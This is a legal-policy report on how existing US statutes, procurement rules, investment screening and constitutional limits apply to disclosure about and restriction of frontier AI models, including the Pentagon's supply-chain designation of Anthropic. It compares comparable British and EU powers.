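### Misleading claims and unfair practices

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A deception case would be easy to bring against a developer that falsely advertised independent tests of its model for biological risks, but much harder to bring against one that made no claims about safety.

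The FTC could instead argue that a release was unfair. It would have to show that the release caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by the release's benefits. In 2024 it brought a case partly on this theory against Rytr, a writing service whose AI could produce fake customer reviews. It set the resulting order aside in December 2025, after the Trump administration called for a review of FTC orders that burdened AI. Bringing a case against a developer merely because somebody might misuse its model would go against that decision.

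When the FTC wins or settles a case, its remedies can go further than those available under most registers. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models built with users' pictures. Its orders often last 20 years and require regular compliance reports. These remedies come after a suspected violation, however, and bind only the company involved.

### The 2026 investigation

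On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide probe of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios reported that the probe had been under way for weeks.

The legal basis is unclear. An inquiry into a whole industry resembles a section 6(b) study, but the FTC can also send civil investigative demands to several companies at once. These are compulsory requests for documents and testimony, used to investigate possible violations of laws such as section 5. Under section 6(b), officials could ask every recipient how it trains and tests its models. A civil investigative demand has to relate to the suspected violation, so an investigation into misleading advertising might never cover a model's size or training data.

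### Disclosure as a condition of sale

A government agency can also ask for information as a customer. Before buying a chatbot service, it could require the developer to submit test results, report each new version and let officials run their own tests. The developer agrees because it wants the contract, so the agency needs no general power to regulate AI.

The Pentagon already learns a good deal about AI models through procurement. It spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing the company to support classified work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Each time Anthropic supplies a new model, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it before approving it for operations. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behaviour with earlier results and with human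 answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations.

But the Pentagon tests for its own purposes, and it mostly uses Claude Gov, which is made for national-security customers and has fewer safeguards than the commercial version. A good test result might be weak evidence of how easily a member of the public could misuse the commercial version.

Contract conditions can affect companies that don't sell directly to the government. The federal contract clause FAR 52.204-30 already prohibits contractors from using certain excluded products in their government work. A similar clause could require contractors to use only models whose developers had filed a standard description with the Commerce Department. An aircraft manufacturer would then have to ask its chatbot supplier for proof of filing, much as McKernon and colleagues wanted buyers throughout the economy to do. The government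 would have to connect the condition to economical and efficient purchasing, which would be easier for models that contractors use on federal projects than for everything a developer makes.

Bullock and colleagues suggest attaching tracking or licensing conditions to contracts under the Defense Production Act's subsidy programme, though the government's influence would depend on how much money it had to spend. Congress could also write conditions itself. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

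A developer can avoid all of these conditions by giving up federal work. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, which a large developer could afford to lose. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. The conditions also don't apply to a developer that sells only to consumers or gives its weights away, because it has no federal contract.

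An agency also does not have to use its buying power to learn about safety. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". That condition removed developers' restrictions on their models but produced no information about the models.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions for the Pentagon, but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare because it did not think Claude was safe for either. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to change its mind. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

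Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. A defence contractor would have had to stop using Anthropic's chatbot even for office tasks unconnected with its military work.

The Pentagon followed this on 3 March with formal designations under two statutes. Both statutes let it exclude a supplier's products to protect sensitive systems, but they define the risk differently.

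| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Purchases covered | The Pentagon's national-security systems | Technology purchases across the federal government |
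| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Judge set the designation aside on 27 August | Court upheld the designation on 25 September |

Anthropic had to bring two cases because Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains.

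### Why the government lost in California

Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over a contract. The government first warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but later dropped that claim. Anthropic's uncontradicted evidence showed that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government's remaining concern was that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that many technology suppliers could do that, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking awkward questions.

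The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It had to tell Congress which less drastic measures it had considered, but its letters did not discuss any. Its regulations called for a risk assessment from the under secretary responsible for intelligence, but the four-page assessment came from Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. On 4 March, two days after the date on his assessment, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to agreement.

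Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She set aside the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's wider ban on dealings with the company. The government had conceded that no statute supported that ban. She also granted a permanent injunction, which still allows agencies to lawfully end their own contracts with Anthropic.

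Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to stop an aircraft manufacturer from using the product in its accounts department. Hegseth's announcement went furthest beyond the law in barring that kind of use.

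### Why the government won in Washington

The D.C. Circuit reached a different result, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad intent. The majority thought Anthropic did so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. The statutory test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

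According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority also pointed to Anthropic's ability to supply updates and to times Claude had refused government requests, although the company had later resolved those problems. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses one system at a time.

Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and should cover only deceptive or subversive conduct like the rest of the list. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* shows that, under the majority's reading, an online software company that can cut off customers for not paying could count as a risk, and so could any developer that can send out updates. Henderson's reading fits the surrounding words better, and it leaves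 the Pentagon free to stop buying a product that does not do what it wants.

### How both rulings can stand

The two courts interpreted different statutes, and neither designation depended on the other. The government told the D.C. Circuit that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions. It agreed that "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostile intent, and that Lin could reasonably find none, but it held that section 4713 does not require such intent.

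The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, whereas the D.C. Circuit attributed the section 4713 designation to the company's refusal to accept a contract term. Both decisions can take effect because they apply to different government actions, even though those actions arose from much the same dispute.

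The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. It cannot make them cut all ties with Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the section 4713 order as an active requirement. The order's scope is not fully clear. For instance, a contractor may not know whether it can keep a payroll system that runs on Claude and covers staff who work on a Pentagon project.

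The decision may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

If the ruling survives, the threat of exclusion will give officials considerable leverage over developers with federal customers. Anthropic estimated that the original measures, including the wider ban, could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, far more than its Pentagon agreement was worth. Officials could use that leverage to demand information, though neither statute requires a developer to disclose anything about its models. The ruling might also discourage disclosure, because the majority relied partly on Anthropic's statement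 that it trains restrictions into Claude. A developer asked to describe its training methods for a register might fear that officials would use its answer in the same way.

### Foreign investment in American developers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses for security risks. It can also review smaller stakes in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the stake gives the investor a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a say in important decisions. The committee's powers come from a permanent section of the Defense Production Act, so they do not expire when the act's temporary sections do.

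Most filings are voluntary, and companies make them because clearance generally protects a deal from being unwound later. Filing is compulsory in some cases where a foreign government has a substantial interest in the investor, and for many investments in a business whose critical technology could not be exported to the investor without a licence. Compulsory filings are due at least 30 days before the deal closes.

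The second rule ties investment review to the Commerce Control List. If BIS had kept and enforced its entry for model weights, some foreign investors in frontier developers would probably have had to file because of the weights alone. Most weights are now EAR99, which does not count as critical technology for this purpose, so removing the entry eliminated a possible source of information about developers.

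Suppose a foreign investment fund wants a board seat at a Californian laboratory. A full filing describes the deal, the fund's owners, and the laboratory's products, government contracts and export classifications. The committee can then ask about the model, and the parties have only a few days to answer. The committee may clear the deal on condition that the fund never sees the weights, and require regular reports to prove it. The President can block the deal. The review could give officials a detailed picture of that laboratory, but they would learn nothing from it about a competitor with only American investors.

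### American investment in Chinese developers

The Treasury's outbound-investment rules, in 31 C.F.R. part 850, cover American investments in certain technology companies linked to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. They took effect on 2 January 2025 under IEEPA, the emergency-powers statute. They are unusual among the older powers because they already use training computation as a legal threshold.

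| AI system the Chinese company develops | Effect on an American investor |
|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10^25 operations | Investment prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Investment prohibited |
| Meant for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use, whatever the computation | Investment generally prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10^23 operations but not covered above | Investor must notify the Treasury |
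| Meant for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots, but not covered above | Investor must notify the Treasury |

An American fund that bought a stake in a Shanghai company with a chatbot trained using 3 × 10^24 operations would have to notify the Treasury. If the company had used 3 × 10^25, the fund could not normally invest. The rules have exceptions, including one for most publicly traded shares.

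The notice is due within 30 days after the deal closes. It must identify the parties, the deal's value, the investor's stake and any board seats. It must also explain which activity makes the deal notifiable and describe the known uses and users of the Chinese company's products. The investor doesn't have to describe how the company trained its model or what dangerous abilities the model has.

To apply the thresholds, though, the fund has to make reasonable inquiries about training computation before it invests. This shows that an operation count can work as a legal trigger even when the person who must apply it did not train the model. The count may be less reliable than a developer's, since the fund depends on what the Shanghai company tells it.

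The 10^23 threshold is one-thousandth of the threshold in BIS's proposed reporting rule for American developers, so the Treasury may learn about quite modest Chinese models. It will not learn through the programme about a Chinese developer that raises its money in China, or about any model made by an ordinary American company. Congress gave the programme its own statute in December 2025 and allowed the Treasury 450 days to write new rules, so the thresholds could change in 2027.

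### How these powers compare with a register

| Requirement | FTC powers | Contract conditions and exclusions | Inbound investment review | Outbound investment rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to come forward | No: FTC chooses whom to ask | Only for companies that want federal work | Partly: for some foreign investments | Partly: American investors must report, but developers need not |
| Public threshold that includes domestic use | No public threshold; can reach domestic models | Possible, but only for suppliers and their products | No model threshold | No: public thresholds, but only for developers linked to China |
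| Notice before deployment | Only if the FTC asks in time | Before government use, but not necessarily before public release | No: notice depends on the date of the investment | No: notice comes after the investment |
| Set content | FTC could ask about all four subjects | Yes, if the contract requires it | No standard description of the model | Little: the deal, the type of system and its uses |
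| Confidentiality | Largely | Largely, through contract terms and general protections | Yes, with limited exceptions | Largely |
| Penalties and ban on use | Small fines for ignoring section 6(b) orders; section 5 cases can lead to deletion of a model | Loss of federal business; can ban a product from federal work | Heavy penalties; can block a deal, but not use of a model | Heavy penalties; can prohibit an investment, but not use of a model |
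| Continuing updates | Yes, if the FTC orders yearly reports | Yes, if the contract requires them | Only if the terms of clearance require them | No general duty to report changes to a model |

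## What limits do the Constitution and the courts set?

No appeals court has decided whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers model weights. The closest precedents concern two academics who wanted to publish encryption programs and a magazine that wanted to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb. None of these cases reached the Supreme Court, so they show how judges reason more than they settle the law.

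### Encryption code

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition, so he would need a licence to "export" it, which included posting it on the internet. Bernstein sued in 1995 and extended his challenge to the EAR the following year, when the government moved regulation of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department.

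In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that source code was a form of expression because cryptographers used it to communicate ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It rejected the government's argument that code was different because it could control a computer directly, reasoning that expression does not lose its protection just because it also does something useful. The majority also found it irrelevant that the rules restricted only exports, since the right at stake was Bernstein's own right to speak.

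The licensing system then failed for three reasons. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which gave them almost unlimited discretion. They had 90 days to act, but no deadline applied once they referred an application to the President. Applicants who were refused could not go to court.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling less than five months after issuing it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the panel could do so, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The case went back to the trial judge, who held in 2003 that Bernstein did not have standing to challenge the new rules. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) reports that a government lawyer had already told her that officials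 would not enforce several parts of them. Other judges may find the 1999 opinion persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

A second encryption ruling still stands, though it decided less than the first. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed book chapter containing such code, but might need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

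The Sixth Circuit gave more weight than the Ninth to what code does. It held that the government could restrict source code if it showed that the restriction served an important interest and would reduce a real rather than conjectural harm. The court did not decide whether the encryption rules met this test, and sent the case back to the lower court because the department had just amended them.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

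In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin ordered *The Progressive* not to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. This was a prior restraint, an order that prevents publication instead of punishing it afterwards, and courts almost never allow one. The judge found that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Two Supreme Court justices had proposed that test in 1971, when the Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government could also cite the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly covers information on nuclear weapons.

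According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc.*, the order soon became pointless because other newspapers published the information, and the government dropped the case and the magazine printed its article that November. No appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

The case gives some support for stopping the release of a particular model that officials can show reproduces a weapon design, but much less support for a general rule against releasing powerful models. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, favour restrictions on dangerous models, but they accept that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones.

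### Are weights speech?

Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, but not its weights. Engineers write, read and discuss algorithms, but nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one, and the weights are instructions for a machine, not a person. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. In Bernstein's case, the Ninth Circuit expressly took no position on whether object code is protected, because it had no evidence of how cryptographers used it to communicate, although Mark and Scher write that the court refused to protect it.

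Bernstein won partly because programmers gave evidence that they exchanged ideas through source code. Researchers who publish model weights could similarly testify that other scientists study and modify the weights to test claims about how models work. A sceptical judge might answer that sharing weights is like sending a colleague a cell culture, and that the ideas are in the accompanying paper.

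Another reply is that the weights may be protected because of what they produce. A digital music file is unreadable too, but the government could not ban it for that reason, because it carries a song. Mark and Scher themselves think that the First Amendment probably protects text that a person creates with a language model, and they note that it also protects people's right to receive information. But unlike a music file, which contains a work that somebody composed, weights can generate text that nobody chose. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a Character.AI chatbot's words as speech at that early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

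The stronger argument is for giving weights less protection than source code, but that does not mean they should have none. A judge could avoid deciding how much they have by assuming they have some and applying the Sixth Circuit's test for source code, which is whether the restriction would reduce a real harm. The outcome would then depend on the government's evidence about the particular model.

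### A ban, a licence and a form

A ban on publishing weights would raise the most serious speech problem. If weights are fully protected speech, the government would probably have to meet the test from the Pentagon Papers case. It would be more likely to win if it persuaded a court that the ban concerned only what the weights do. Mark and Scher point out that courts have upheld limits on several kinds of software for this reason, including code that helps people make untraceable "ghost guns".

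A developer that needs a licence for a hosted service can operate it once officials approve. Mark and Scher write that if the First Amendment applies, the licensing system needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must justify any refusal. A court might demand more if officials tested models for their answers on particular subjects, such as biological weapons. Mark and Scher think the government could still win. They cite a 2010 ruling in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train two terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that either group was about to attack the United States.

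Most of these safeguards were missing when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models by letter in June 2026. The letter set no standard for approval, and export law gives developers little access to the courts. The Ninth Circuit had objected to the same two defects in 1999.

Courts apply a different test to reporting requirements because they compel speech rather than restrict it. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can generally make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. That case concerned public advertising, and a confidential report is usually easier to defend. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment firm's objection to reporting the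 shares it managed to a regulator, partly because only the regulator would see the information.

However, a promise of confidentiality does not make every government demand for information lawful. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's demand for the names of charities' major donors. The state had promised to keep the names private, but it collected far more than it used, and the demand could frighten donors away. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses report on how their services might expose children to harmful material. The judges objected that it made companies give opinions on a controversial subject.

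A register could safely include a model's size, its training computation and the results of tests the developer has already run. A question about whether the model spreads "misinformation" would invite the objection that succeeded in California. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, adds a modest limit. Since a 1950 case about reports to the FTC, courts have asked whether an agency has authority to demand the information, whether the demand is definite enough, and whether the information is reasonably relevant.

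In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), which Mark and Scher cite, the federal appeals court in New York rejected a free-speech challenge to a registration requirement for people selling software that signaled when to trade. The judges did not treat the software as speech, because customers were supposed to follow its signals automatically. Most people who use a chatbot read the answer and decide what to do with it, so the precedent fits a general-purpose model less well.

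### Getting an export control into court

Most people who challenge a federal agency rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to take public comments on most rules and lets courts cancel decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to law. 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts actions under ECRA from both provisions. A developer therefore cannot have an export control cancelled merely because BIS ignored evidence, explained its decision poorly or treated a competitor more leniently. Exporters were in much the same position under the previous statute. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) described a constitutional claim as about the only way to get a court to review a decision.

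Constitutional claims remain available under ECRA too, because courts do not read a statute as barring them unless Congress clearly intended to. A developer can also claim that an official acted ultra vires, meaning entirely outside the powers Congress granted. This claim is very hard to win, and the Supreme Court compared it to a Hail Mary pass in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). The challenger must usually identify a specific prohibition that the agency violated, and showing that the agency misread its statute is not enough.

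Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, went to court after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labour, arguing that ECRA did not allow the department to list companies for human-rights abuses. In 2022 the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company was unlikely to show an error extreme enough to meet the legal test.

A developer arguing that remote use of a model is not an export would face the same difficulty. A judge might think the developer had the better reading and still not find BIS's reading wrong enough to overturn. A developer would have a better chance if officials skipped the process that section 4817 prescribes for identifying an emerging technology, because Congress spelled out the steps. A developer could also disobey the order and argue in its defence that it had exported nothing, but few companies would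 risk criminal penalties to test a point of law.

Export controls are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review, so a company could not challenge one as arbitrary under that law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act has no comparable exemption. The Defense Production Act exempts its rules from the Administrative Procedure Act's procedures but not from its provisions on judicial review, so a company could challenge a quarterly reporting rule as arbitrary.

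### Stretching an old statute

For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may give weight to an agency's experience, particularly if the agency adopted its reading early and kept to it. An agency that newly reads a decades-old law as giving it power over AI cannot point to an early or long-standing interpretation.

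*Loper Bright* may matter less for export controls than for other laws, because it interpreted a section of the Administrative Procedure Act that does not apply to ECRA. The dispute over hosted access also depends partly on the meaning of "release", which BIS defined in its own regulations. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), courts defer to an agency's reading of its own rule only if the rule is genuinely ambiguous and the reading reflects the agency's considered judgement. They do not defer to a new reading that takes companies by surprise. BIS would struggle to meet that standard if it now treated remote use as an export of software, because it told cloud companies for years that it was not.

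Another obstacle is the major-questions doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly if it wants to delegate decisions of vast economic or political significance (SCOTUSblog, *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*, 2026). The Supreme Court used it in 2023 to stop the Biden administration from cancelling $430 billion in student loans under a power to "waive or modify" the rules of loan programmes. The law firm Venable (2026) notes that the Court has not settled how significant a decision must be to trigger the doctrine, or whether the doctrine is a strict rule or just one aid to interpretation.

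A section 705 survey is unlikely to trigger the major questions doctrine. Even the quarterly reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would have placed only a modest burden on a small number of companies. By contrast, rationing chips so that only approved developers could train large models would put a whole industry under licence, a step Bullock and colleagues call unprecedented. Mark and Scher conclude that the doctrine would require Congress to pass new legislation before an agency could run a general licensing scheme.

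### IEEPA after the tariff ruling

In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The statute lets the President "regulate" importation, but the majority held that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax. When Congress allows tariffs, it says so and usually sets limits. No earlier President had read IEEPA to allow tariffs in the statute's almost fifty years. The government's reading would also have made part of the statute unconstitutional, because "regulate" applies to exports too, and the Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports.

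This reasoning does not undermine most restrictions on AI. The majority listed blocking imports and prohibiting transactions among the ordinary uses of IEEPA, and an order barring American developers from serving a foreign intelligence agency would be similar. Charging developers for permission to export would be much riskier. The majority declined to say how far the power to regulate imports extends beyond tariffs.

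The justices disagreed about the major-questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts applied it, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. He rejected an exception for emergencies and said that tariffs' effect on foreign relations did not exempt them either, but he left open how the doctrine applies to other powers over foreign affairs. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to decide the case. Justice Kavanaugh, whose dissent Justices Thomas and Alito joined, would have made an exception for foreign affairs. It is therefore uncertain whether the doctrine would apply to a restriction on AI exports.

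IEEPA also has its own protection for speech. Under 50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3), the President may not use it to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials" such as books, films and artworks. The exemption does not cover materials whose export the government already controls on certain national-security grounds. According to Harvard Law Review, Fable 5 and its outputs are arguably informational materials, and Legion LegalTech made the same argument in its suit. But the June letter relied on ECRA, which has no such exemption. The nearest equivalent is the exclusion of published material from the EAR.

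The Treasury reads the exemption to cover only works that already exist. On that reading, finished weights might qualify, but a chatbot's answer would not, because it does not exist until somebody asks for it. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia accepted this interpretation when it upheld the conviction of an engineer who had supplied chemical-industry software to Iranian companies. However, the court was deferring to the Treasury, which courts no longer do in the same way.

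Two cases from 2020 favour developers. Federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok, partly because limiting the service would indirectly limit the videos its users shared with people abroad. A hosted model also carries information across borders, but it generates that information on request. The exemption restricts the President's power to regulate or prohibit, not his power to investigate. Requiring cloud providers only to report on foreign customers would therefore be legally safer than requiring them to refuse service.

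### Orders without reasons

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may not take a company's property without due process, which normally means telling the company why and letting it respond. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals, to give up its wind-farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in 2014 that officials should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence first and let it answer. If the government told a developer to withdraw a model and gave no written reasons, the developer could ask for the same treatment. In a real emergency, officials may be able to act first and explain soon afterwards.

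The government could reply that a developer has no property right at stake. Ralls already owned its wind-farm projects, but the Supreme Court said in 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. The developer might point to its existing contracts and its lost American sales, although an export order would not legally forbid those sales. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define in advance what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

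A developer that won would normally get an explanation and a hearing, but its model might still stay offline. The developer would have a stronger claim if officials had acted to punish its public criticism, as Judge Lin found in Anthropic's supply-chain case in California. That claim concerns the developer's own speech, so the court would not have to decide whether a model's weights or answers are speech.

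### From least to most exposed

The ranking below is an estimate of how likely a court would be to find each use unlawful if it considered the merits. A company challenging an export control would have a harder time getting a court to do so. Demands for information rank as legally safer than restrictions because they rest on clearer statutory wording and don't prevent anyone from releasing a model.

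| Rank | Use of existing law | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least exposed) | A single confidential survey of known developers, under section 705 or by the FTC | Clear power to ask and long practice; factual questions raise few speech problems |
| 2 | Disclosure as a condition of a federal contract | The developer can decline the contract; riskier if the condition covers unrelated products |
| 3 | A permanent reporting duty under section 705 | The statute allows regulations and the burden is small, but an indefinite duty is new |
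| 4 | A published export-control entry for closed weights | Applies to actual transfers under a public standard; the speech status of weights is unsettled |
| 5 | An IEEPA ban on serving named foreign adversaries | Prohibiting transactions is a normal use, but the exemption for informational materials may apply |
| 6 | A court order under the Atomic Energy Act against one model | Has a precedent, but needs strong proof that the model would reveal weapons data |
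| 7 | A letter barring all foreigners from a hosted model | Depends on treating access as an export; no public standard and weak procedural protection |
| 8 | Licensing all large training runs by rationing chips | New, very broad and based on general wording, so the major-questions doctrine is a serious threat |
| 9 (most exposed) | A general ban on publishing powerful models' weights | Possible prior restraint without proof about each model; BIS would also have to change its rule on published material |

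## Could other countries do the same under their own laws?

Britain, the European Union, Canada, Japan and China can all restrict some transfers of model weights under laws they passed for other purposes. China's powers are the broadest of the five. Canada already runs a register similar to the one Hadfield and colleagues proposed, but for military goods. None of these laws would require a developer to report a general-purpose model that it trained, used and sold only at home.

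### Britain's export controls

The UK's *Export Control Act 2002* lets ministers control exports of goods, transfers of technology and technical assistance given overseas. The Export Control Order 2008, which contains the detailed rules, defines technology as specific information needed to develop, produce or use goods or software. According to 3PB, a barristers' chambers, an AI model meets that definition only if it contains or conveys technical information about a controlled item. To control the weights of general-purpose models as a class, ministers would probably have to add an entry for them to the control list, as BIS did in January 2025.

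The UK rules depend more on where people are than on their nationality. The law firm Fieldfisher explains that they apply to anyone in the UK who transfers technology to someone outside it. Letting a Canadian engineer in London work with unpublished weights is therefore not normally an export, but doing the same in San Francisco would probably be a deemed export.

Britain also has a version of the is-informed letter. The government's Export Control Joint Unit can tell a company that it needs a licence for an unlisted item. One of the grounds listed in the University of Cambridge's *End Use Controls* is a risk that foreign armed forces, police, security services or intelligence agencies will use the item. This control applies to countries under arms embargoes and a few others, and Britain added China in 2022. Ministers could use it to stop a British developer from sending closed weights to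 a company that works for Chinese intelligence, but not to shut out a hospital in Toronto, as the American letter of June 2026 did.

Software and technology in the public domain are exempt from this control, so it would not cover open-weight models. Section 8 of the 2002 Act also prevents ministers from restricting the publication of information unless the restriction is necessary.

Hosted access fits the Act's power over technical assistance better than its power over technology. The UK Parliament defined technical assistance as services that people use, or could use, in connection with developing, producing or using any goods or technology. A hosted model that helps an engineer in Turkey design a pump is plausibly such a service, even though she never receives the weights. Ministers have so far aimed controls on technical assistance mainly at weapons programmes and embargoed countries,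 so they would need a new order to cover ordinary chatbot use.

Exporters can often use an open general licence, which permits a type of export without an individual application, though they must usually register first. If Britain added closed model weights to its export-control list, it could let developers send them to friendly countries under such a licence, on condition that they describe each model. A developer with no foreign customers would still have no reason to register.

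### Britain's investment screening

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires buyers to notify the government before their stake in a company in any of 17 sensitive fields, including AI, rises above 25%, and again before it passes higher thresholds. The Act applies to both British and foreign buyers. A deal that needed approval and did not get it is void, and the buyer may face a fine of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher.

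The regulations Parliament approved in 2021 define the AI field by purpose. They cover companies that research AI, or develop products that use it, for any of three purposes: identifying or tracking people, objects or events; advanced robotics; or cybersecurity. A developer whose model finds flaws in software is probably covered, but one that sells a writing assistant might not be, however much computation it used.

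Ministers can also review deals that the parties did not have to report, including purchases and licences of assets such as designs or software. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They could presumably block a particular licence for model weights in the same way, without adding anything to Britain's export-control list.

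Officials could learn a great deal from the screening process about a developer that is being sold. But the compulsory notification comes from the buyer and is about the deal, so a developer whose owners never sell may train several generations of models without appearing in the system.

### Can a European authority send an export-control letter?

The European Union (2021) controls dual-use exports through Regulation 2021/821. The rules are the same in all 27 member states, but national authorities issue the licences. The regulation's definition of an export includes sending software or technology out of the EU electronically and "making available in an electronic form" such software and technology to people outside the EU.

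A government that wanted to control hosted access could rely on the second phrase, because a customer can use software online without receiving a copy. But the phrase could also mean only that the customer can download the software, and the definition is unclear about which meaning applies. Even on the broader reading, the developer would need a licence only if the EU or a member state had listed the model, or if one of the regulation's catch-all controls applied.

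Article 4 contains the main catch-all. A national authority can require a licence for an unlisted item by informing the exporter that someone may intend to use it for:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can carry them;
- a "military end-use" in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts of military items that somebody has already exported from the EU illegally.

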